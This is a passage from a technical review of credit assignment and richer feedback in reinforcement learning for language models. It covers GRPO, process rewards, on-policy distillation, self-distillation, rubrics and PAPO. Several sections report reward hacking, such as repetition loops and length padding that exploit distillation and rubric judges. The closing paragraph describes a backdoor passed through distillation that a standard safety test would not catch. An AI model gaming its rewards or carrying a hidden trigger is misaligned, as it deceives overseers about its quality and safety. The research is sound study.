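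The calculation treats all tokens as equally uncertain, but a token that the policy was almost sure to write has a gradient close to zero, so routine text adds little noise. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. This calculation gives the same factor if noise means variance, but a factor of 10 if it means standard deviation. Zhang later cautions that any such multiplier depends on more than length.

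Current training involves very long episodes. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025. In one setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Agents that operate a desktop computer can use up to a million tokens.

GRPO's updates vary somewhat between tokens because PPO's probability ratio multiplies each token's advantage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, point out that this ratio unintentionally assigns credit. If a token in a correct answer has fallen from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1 since the policy wrote it, its ratio is 1/9, so it gets the weakest update when it most needs reinforcement. Setting every ratio to 1 on Qwen3-4B gave similar final accuracy and smoother training, so the uneven weights were not providing useful credit.

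### Sampling continuations

The most direct way to measure credit is to continue from the same point several times. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues developed for mathematical reasoning, brought this idea to language-model training by sampling several continuations from intermediate points in an answer and using their average reward in place of PPO's learned value estimate. It did better than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems.

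The method takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations from each of 20 points produces 160 partial answers, about as much text as 80 full ones. The estimates are also noisy. Detecting a step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 55% calls for a standard error of no more than about 2.5 percentage points on the difference, which takes around 800 continuations from the point before the step and 800 from the point after it.

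Resets use samples more selectively. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) take a failed answer, ask the model to find its first mistake, and sample four continuations from just before that point. They compare these four only with one another and train the model only on the new text. They also sample four answers from the prompt as usual.

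In their theory, how much the choice of reset point matters depends on $p$, the share of situations in which a clearly better action is available. Compared with resetting at random, using a perfect locator reduces the number of samples in their guarantee by a factor of $1/p^2$ and raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of $1/(2p)$. If $p$ is 0.1, these factors are 100 and 5.

With about eight answers per prompt for every method, random resets did about as well as GRPO. Resetting at what the model identified as its mistake gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter model and on six of ten for a 7-billion-parameter model. On coding problems, these resets reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO.

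The evidence for better reasoning is weaker than these counts suggest. All the models in the ten-benchmark comparison trained on olympiad mathematics problems. On new problems of that kind, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after training with resets. Its largest gains were on science and commonsense questions, where some results varied widely between runs.

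The model also had trouble locating its own mistakes. Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the reference, Samanta and colleagues found that only about half of the resets came at or before the first error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded after 28.7% of these resets, compared with 16.3% of those that came too late. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to agents, adding extra credit only in the parts of a run that its method identifies as pivotal.

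### Trees and Shapley values

If several answers in a group begin the same way, the group already allows some comparisons between different continuations. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) arranges a group's answers in a tree that branches wherever they diverge. The value of each shared beginning is the average reward of the answers that start with it.

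For example, suppose four of eight answers start with a substitution, and three of them are correct. The other four start by squaring both sides, and one of them is correct. The average reward is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after the substitution and 0.25 after squaring. The correct answer that started by squaring gets an advantage of −0.25 for that choice and +0.75 for what followed. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give every token in that answer +0.5.

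This requires no extra sampling. Tran and colleagues combine these comparisons with GRPO's advantages, and report higher accuracy than GRPO and PPO within similar training time on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. However, long answers usually diverge early, and once a branch contains only one answer, all its later tokens get the same advantage again.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the final reward among the steps. A step's share is the average change in reward from adding it to the steps already present, taken over all possible orders of adding the steps. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 only if it contains both of two steps. Shapley values give each step a credit of 0.5. Crediting each step with the reward lost by removing it would instead give each a credit of 1, for a total of 2, because removing either step loses the whole reward.

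An exact calculation for $n$ steps must consider $2^n$ combinations, about a million for 20 steps, so practical methods approximate it. In *SSVPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) rearrange reasoning steps into alternative chains to estimate each step's contribution, and use steps with zero credit to find text that can be cut. Across seven benchmarks, they report accuracy gains of up to 11.6%, token reductions of up to 18.1%, and better results than VinePPO. But rearranged steps may not form a sensible argument, and a step's average contribution over many arrangements can differ from its effect at the point where the policy wrote it.

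### Learned step checkers

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of an answer, so there is no need to sample continuations for every new answer. Its training labels can come from people or from continuations sampled in advance. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer.

If step scores are summed and each reasonable step earns 0.9, a policy can raise its total by writing more steps. The total can also hide a fatal error. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is 37%. According to Zhang, a method called PURE therefore judges a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum.

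Another solution is to reward each step for the change in the chance of success instead of the chance itself, so a padding step, which leaves that chance unchanged, earns nothing. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any fixed policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, whereas rewarding the expected outcome after each step can make a worse policy optimal. For text, rewarding the change is an instance of the potential-based bonuses described earlier, with the chance of success as the potential.

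Step checkers are harder to build for agents. Whether a search query was useful depends on results the agent has not yet seen, and a search that finds nothing may still have been the best choice. Sampling continuations to label the steps requires running the environment again. Zhang describes AgentPRM, a method that avoids most of these reruns by learning from changes in its own value estimates, with a reported eightfold gain in sample efficiency.

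### The return of learned value functions

Several systems from 2026 have gone back to learned value functions, partly for speed. GRPO has to wait for the slowest answer in each group, which can take a long time for agents because their runs vary greatly in length. With a value function, training needs only one run per prompt and can use it as soon as it finishes.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a method, SAO, and its use in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. They pretrain the value function, update it twice for every policy update, and keep its attention layers fixed because training them was unstable. They skip text from the environment when calculating advantages, since the policy did not write it.

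They compared SAO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model, using the same limits on probability changes for both:

| Benchmark | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Better credit assignment is only one possible reason for the gains. Each SAO batch contained 128 different prompts, while each GRPO batch contained 16 prompts with eight answers each, and SAO also trained on more recent runs. A more specific test compared estimating a value for each token with estimating one for each agent step. After 400 training steps, the per-token version scored 66.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 62.8% for the better of two per-step versions.

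The quality of the value function matters a great deal. Replacing it with a running average of each prompt's recent rewards lowered the BeyondAIME score from 74.8% to 55.3%. *Li²SAO* (2026) likewise treats errors from a value function without pretraining as the central problem. However, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains on one rollout per prompt with no value function, and reports that this works in long runs and with large models. Some of the benefit of single rollouts may therefore not come from token-level credit.

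Qi and colleagues found simpler causes for some of the instability. Their value function sometimes predicted success rates below 0 or above 1, and restricting its output to the possible range of rewards stabilised training. They also stopped dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, to avoid the problem with small divisors described earlier. With one answer per prompt, their method beat a group-based baseline with 16 answers per prompt on one 30-billion-parameter model and matched it on another. Both methods used the same total number of answers, but the comparison leaves out the computation and memory needed to train the value function.

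### The dispute over process rewards

Developers disagree about whether to reward individual steps or only the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential early case for step labels, compared reward models for mathematics by having each choose the best of 500 solutions. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcomes at every dataset size. In this comparison, a larger reward model provided the step labels in place of people.

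The DeepSeek-R1 team decided against process rewards. They argued that general reasoning has no clearly defined steps, and that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. They also expected the policy to exploit a learned checker, which would then need retraining. But they still considered such checkers useful for ranking finished answers.

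These positions are compatible. Choosing among 500 finished solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them, whereas reinforcement learning keeps searching for text that the checker overrates. The 2023 result shows that step labels can train a better judge, but not that a policy learns better from that judge's scores.

### Are outcomes enough in principle?

Jia and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are not fundamentally harder to learn from. They consider a fixed dataset of $n$ runs with $H$ steps each, where the learner sees only the total reward of each run. The learner picks the step rewards $\hat r$ that best explain these totals. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated performance is then at most about

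$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that collected the data. Learning from step rewards also depends on $C$, so outcome feedback adds only a power of $H$.

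This is surprising, because errors in different steps could cancel in the total. The proof relies on runs that pass through the same situation by different routes. Suppose two routes lead into a situation and two lead out, and the data contain all four combinations. If the estimated totals are right for all four, both routes in must have the same error, and both routes out must have the opposite error. The totals are therefore enough to compare the two routes in with each other, and likewise the two routes out.

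In text, different sequences of words never lead to the same situation, because the situation includes everything written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that coverage of individual situations then reduces to coverage of whole answers, which can be exponentially worse. For the lock with 20 left-or-right choices, $C$ is about a million if the data come from random guesses and the situation includes all earlier choices.

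Coverage can still be good if the model already succeeds sometimes. A policy that keeps only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, makes each of them $1/p$ times as likely, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 10%, $C$ is only 10 for that policy. The theorem is therefore most reassuring for problems the model already solves fairly often. Even then, the number of runs in the guarantee grows with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps, though real training may need far fewer.

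The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects its own data. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when coverage, suitably defined, is good. But they construct a problem with only two steps in which the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, while the number needed with step rewards grows only about quadratically.

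Emadi makes a more general argument against relying on outcomes. If each later step multiplies the detectable difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor $\eta$, the signal about a step $h$ steps before the end shrinks as $\eta^h$. With $\eta = 0.85$, an initial signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 samples, outcomes are informative only about roughly the last 47 steps. Reaching twice as far back would take about 20 million samples. Sampling more continuations from one point helps little if their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them provides at most as much information as ten independent ones.

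This limit need not lower the final score much. If good and bad early steps lead to nearly the same outcomes, their credit is nearly zero by definition, so a policy loses little by getting one of them wrong. But small losses can add up over many steps, and a developer may want each step to be sound for its own sake. The effect of an early mistake that the policy never corrects does not fade, so $\eta$ would be close to 1 and outcomes would still reveal the mistake.

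*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates that learning to check a chain of $n$ steps takes about $n/\ln n$ times fewer examples with step labels, if no step is redundant. For 20 steps, that is 6.7 times fewer examples. But each example then needs 20 labels instead of one, so the total number of labels roughly triples.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Experiments that compare methods after the same number of updates can favour process rewards, because they ignore the tokens and time needed to produce those rewards. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared methods at equal generated tokens or equal training time, in 1,668 runs on six models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, process rewards from sampled continuations beat GRPO per update, but finished 14.3 percentage points behind it at equal tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. None of the four kinds of process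 reward tested beat GRPO at equal training time.

At equal compute, choosing prompts with a predicted pass rate near one half improved results by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. These gains may partly reflect faster early learning, since GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them.

This is strong evidence against sampling continuations at every step when training small models, but weaker evidence against sources of step rewards that need less compute. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained on grade-school mathematics reached 63.7% with process rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone. A mixture with 10% weight on process rewards reached only 49.3%, which is worse than either alone and hard to explain if step feedback simply adds information.

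Process rewards may also help more in longer tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards a policy for reaching the main points of a reference solution. On a task that required a sequence of matrix operations, this method's advantage over outcome rewards grew with the length of the sequence. The method needs a reference solution for each problem, which developers seldom have for open-ended agent work.

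## Feedback that carries more than one number

Step rewards are one way to get more out of a rollout than a single verdict. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, however long the rollout is. The average amount depends on the pass rate $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 5%, a pass provides 4.3 bits because it is surprising, but the much more common failure provides only 0.07.

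*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why a longer rollout doesn't provide more information about the reward. The policy writes the rollout before it is scored, so the gradient of the rollout's log-probability contains no new information about the reward. That information must all come from the advantage, which is one number. At one bit per answer, training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each can take in at most 320,000 bits about the reward, or 40 kilobytes.

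Predicting text provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that models receive about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. Its estimates for reinforcement learning are less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for long chains of reasoning and less than one bit per million tokens for long agent tasks.

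### What the count leaves out

These figures are upper limits, calculated as if all bits were equally useful. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics while changing only 13 parameters. GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it to 83%. They attribute the difference to irrelevant wording in the written solutions, all of which imitation has to fit. A reward depends only on success, so the irrelevant details average out over many samples.

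The task may also have required little learning. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which the untrained model scored 88.2%, so much of the gain could come from following the answer format.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar argument, which it labels speculative, and also says that a few well-targeted bits are enough only when the base model is close to solving the task. *bits per sample* agrees that bits from rewards are more valuable, but says that rewards provide many of them only within a narrow range of pass rates.

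The count is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learns, but it does show how much information a single verdict leaves out. For example, a failed program often produces an error message that identifies the faulty line, and a reward of 0 leaves out that message.

### A teacher that scores every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. Usually the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the teacher score the student's rollouts instead. In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described a simple version:

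1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets the advantage $A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher.
4. An ordinary policy-gradient update follows.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. The advantage is −2.3 if the teacher would have given it 0.05, and +0.18 if the teacher would have given it 0.6. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it.

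An 8-billion-parameter student trained to imitate 400,000 solutions scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines also cites a Qwen team model that reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

In a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then distilled the result back into the original model. The student matched the trained model in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. But it was copying a strategy that the first run had already found, so the saving applies only when a suitable teacher exists. In tests of small models on competition mathematics, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that distillation made correct answers easier to sample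 without enlarging the set of problems the student could solve.

### The model as its own teacher

A model can often spot its mistake once it sees an error message. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this to replace the separate teacher. Their method, SDPO, runs each answer and collects feedback $f$, which can include an error message and a correct answer from the same group. The same model then rescores the original answer with the feedback in its prompt. The advantage of a possible next token $v$ is

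$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The rescored probabilities fell mainly where the code set the end of the range. Rescoring adds little computation because the model doesn't write a new answer. A group in which every answer fails can still produce an update, because the error messages show what went wrong.

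On 131 competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Averaging SDPO's advantages into one number per answer still beat GRPO, so the feedback helps even when it doesn't locate the mistake, though locating it helps further.

The training and final tests used the same problems, and half of the final tests were visible during training, so these figures partly measure learning those particular problems. On science and tool-use questions, where the training and test questions were separate, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The only feedback on those questions was a correct answer from the group.

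SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models. SDPO also needs a teacher that changes slowly. When the teacher was the latest version of the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged.

For agents, *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) rescores each action after the model sees its consequence. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) has the model diagnose each failure and keep a growing list of lessons for the teacher's prompt.

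### Rubrics

Many tasks have no automatic check. A rubric divides the judgement of an answer into criteria, such as "names the correct dose" or "advises seeing a doctor". A judge model decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is usually the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad c_j(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$$

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% when trained with rubric rewards, compared with 23.9% when the judge gave each answer a single grade from 1 to 10. HealthBench itself scores by rubric, which favours the method, but rubric rewards also did better on multiple-choice science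 questions.

Ten yes-or-no verdicts could provide up to 10 bits, but adding them with equal weights gives only 11 possible totals, so the reward provides at most 3.5 bits. For example, 252 different sets of verdicts all score 0.5. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates quality from the pattern of verdicts, giving more weight to criteria that distinguish the current answers. This raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.7 points over GRPO. Standardising each criterion separately, as GDPO does, would also keep the pattern.

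In the best version in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the judge sees the whole rubric and assigns one grade, with no adding up of verdicts. Much of the benefit of rubrics may therefore come from a better single number.

A sum also lets an answer make up for failing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose the correct dose has a weight of 1, two important criteria have weights of 0.7 each and three optional ones have weights of 0.3 each. An answer with the wrong dose that meets everything else earns 70% of the total weight, while one that gets only the dose right earns 30%.

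Judging can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), 50 training steps cost about $12 in judge fees, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer.

### What a labeller could add to a choice

A labeller who prefers one medical answer to another usually knows why, but the recorded choice doesn't include the reason. If the rejected answer recommended ten times the right dose, the reward model has to learn from many other pairs whether dose, tone or length determined the choice.

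| Feedback | What it keeps | Extra work for the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | The reason for the choice, and often the place of the mistake | Explaining the mistake |
| Edit | The place of the mistake and a correction | Finding the right dose and rewriting the text |
| Fine-grained labels | Which sentences or qualities were good or bad | A separate decision for each one |

If a critique takes five times as long as a choice, it is worth collecting only if it helps more than five further choices would. Its value depends partly on how it is used in training. For example, an original response and its edited version can form a preference pair that differs only at the correction, but DPO may then make both versions less likely if the model represents them similarly.

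A critique can prompt a better second attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the policy to give that second answer on its first attempt. Hübotter and colleagues tested a simpler form of this on their coding problems, training the model to imitate successful answers it wrote after seeing feedback. This method reached 42.7%, close to GRPO and well below SDPO, and needed twice as many generated answers. In that test, feedback was more useful for rescoring the original attempt than for generating a new answer to imitate.

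*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compares two kinds of feedback by putting each in the prompt of a model that rescores solutions containing errors. A critique changed the model's probabilities at the errors, but a reference solution changed them no more there than elsewhere. The model's own critiques gave most of the improvement over GRPO that better-informed critiques gave, so developers may not need people to write every critique.

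Fine-grained criteria also make AI preference labels more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues asked judge models to score approved medical answers and deliberately altered versions of them. Judges of every size were more likely to rank the approved answer higher when they had a rubric, and small judges improved most.

Rubrics written by people led to a HealthBench score of 34.8%, about the same as the 35.9% from rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answer, the score was 32.0%. Expert knowledge therefore helped, but experts didn't have to write the criteria themselves. Imitating expert answers directly gave only 20.4%.

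### More feedback, more to exploit

The main objection to denser feedback is that every added score is one more that can diverge from real quality. Thinking Machines calls its distillation reward "unhackable" because a low divergence from the teacher always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a loophole in which students' answers abruptly grew long and repetitive until they hit the length limit, and accuracy dropped sharply.

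Once a text has started repeating itself, more repetition is the most predictable continuation, even for a good model. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a Qwen3-8B teacher took over from students that were stuck in loops and continued the loop 93% of the time. A student therefore receives a penalty for entering a loop but almost none for staying in it. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that padding also improves the average score per token. If 100 tokens of reasoning have a total advantage of −50, their average is −0.5, and adding 900 repeated tokens with an advantage of zero brings it to −0.05.

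The teacher rarely writes such answers itself, so measuring the probability of the whole answer would expose them, but training on one token at a time does not. The problem also occurs in larger students, including the 35-billion-parameter model in *SimpleOPD* (2026). Dropping cut-off answers from the update reduces it, as does penalizing the student for moving away from its starting point.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how policies exploit rubrics. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of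 a two-part criterion.

Both runs used the same rubrics, so the number of scores can't explain why their results differed. Even with a better judge in training, strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric but the original when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step to make the list harder to exploit, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before training starts.

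### A quality score that only correct answers can earn

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in mathematics, where an exact check is also available. To distinguish careful solutions from lucky guesses, a judge model compares each solution with a reference and scores its reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1.

With the quality score as the only reward, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0%. Its answers then became much longer, because the judge gave credit to long answers even when they were wrong. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's scores approached the maximum.

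Multiplying the quality score by correctness, so that wrong answers earned nothing, prevented the collapse. But accuracy peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% reached with correctness alone. Tan and colleagues attribute this to GRPO standardising the combined reward only once, so that the result mostly reflects the gap between right and wrong answers and carries little signal about which correct answers are better. PAPO therefore computes two advantages and adds them together. The first standardises correctness over the whole group, and the second standardises quality among the correct answers only and is zero for wrong ones.

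For example, suppose four of eight answers are wrong, two are correct with sound reasoning, and two are correct with minor flaws:

| | Correctness only | Correctness × quality | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sound reasoning | +1 | +1.51 | +2 |
| Correct, minor flaws | +1 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −1 |

PAPO reached 51.3% and beat its baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks. It did worse than GRPO when random scores replaced the judge's, so the gain doesn't come merely from adding a signal to groups that otherwise provide no training signal. On correct answers, the judge agreed with human graders 94.6% of the time.

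The explanation for multiplication's weak result is less convincing. In the example, multiplication keeps 60% of PAPO's gap between sound and flawed solutions. When every answer in a group is correct, the two methods give identical advantages. The difference in results must therefore come from mixed groups, where PAPO's advantages are also larger overall.

PAPO's protection also depends on group size. In groups of eight, as in the main experiments, a correct answer always gets a higher advantage than a wrong one. But in a group of 16 with 11 correct answers, if ten of those had sound solutions and one had a flawed solution, the flawed one would get an advantage of −2.49, below the −1.48 of a wrong answer.

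### Comparing the options

| Feedback | Where the information comes from | Who checks it | How a policy can game it | Can the student surpass the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's token scores | Another model | Nobody, unless training adds an outcome reward | Repetition that the teacher also predicts | Not by matching alone |
| Self-distillation | Error messages, correct answers or critiques | The environment, though the model interprets the result | Fitting the visible tests | Yes, since the teacher improves too |
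| Rubric | Experts or a strong model | A judge model | Meeting the criteria without a better answer | Yes, if the judge can recognise a better answer |
| Human critiques and edits | Labellers | The labellers, or a second reviewer | Mistakes that labellers overlook | Yes with critiques, but hardly by copying edits |
| PAPO | An answer key and a judge model | An exact check for correctness, the judge for quality | Reasoning that only looks sound | Yes |

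Hübotter and colleagues report that a student outperformed its teacher. Before training, the model solved 42.5% of the coding problems with feedback in its prompt. After training, it solved 48.3% without feedback.

A student can also surpass a separate teacher by going further in the direction the teacher moved. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) does this by adding $(\lambda-1)(\log\pi_T - \log\pi_B)$ to each token's advantage, where $\pi_B$ is the student before training and $\lambda$ is typically 1.25. If the student initially gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the new target is about 0.48, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Students trained this way outperformed teachers that had each specialised in one field. The added term also magnifies any mistakes the teacher picked up while specialising.

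An outcome reward can provide a check on the teacher, but the two signals may differ greatly in size. In one run in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), the reward's gradient was about 10,000 times as large as the teacher's, and the final reward was 0.07. Rescaling the teacher's gradient, and using it only where it was compatible with the reward, raised the final reward to 0.82.

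A student can learn behaviour from its teacher that a check on the task doesn't measure. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a teacher to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a trigger. When some of the distillation prompts contained the trigger, the student learned the same behaviour. On harmful requests without the trigger, it refused more often than before, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.
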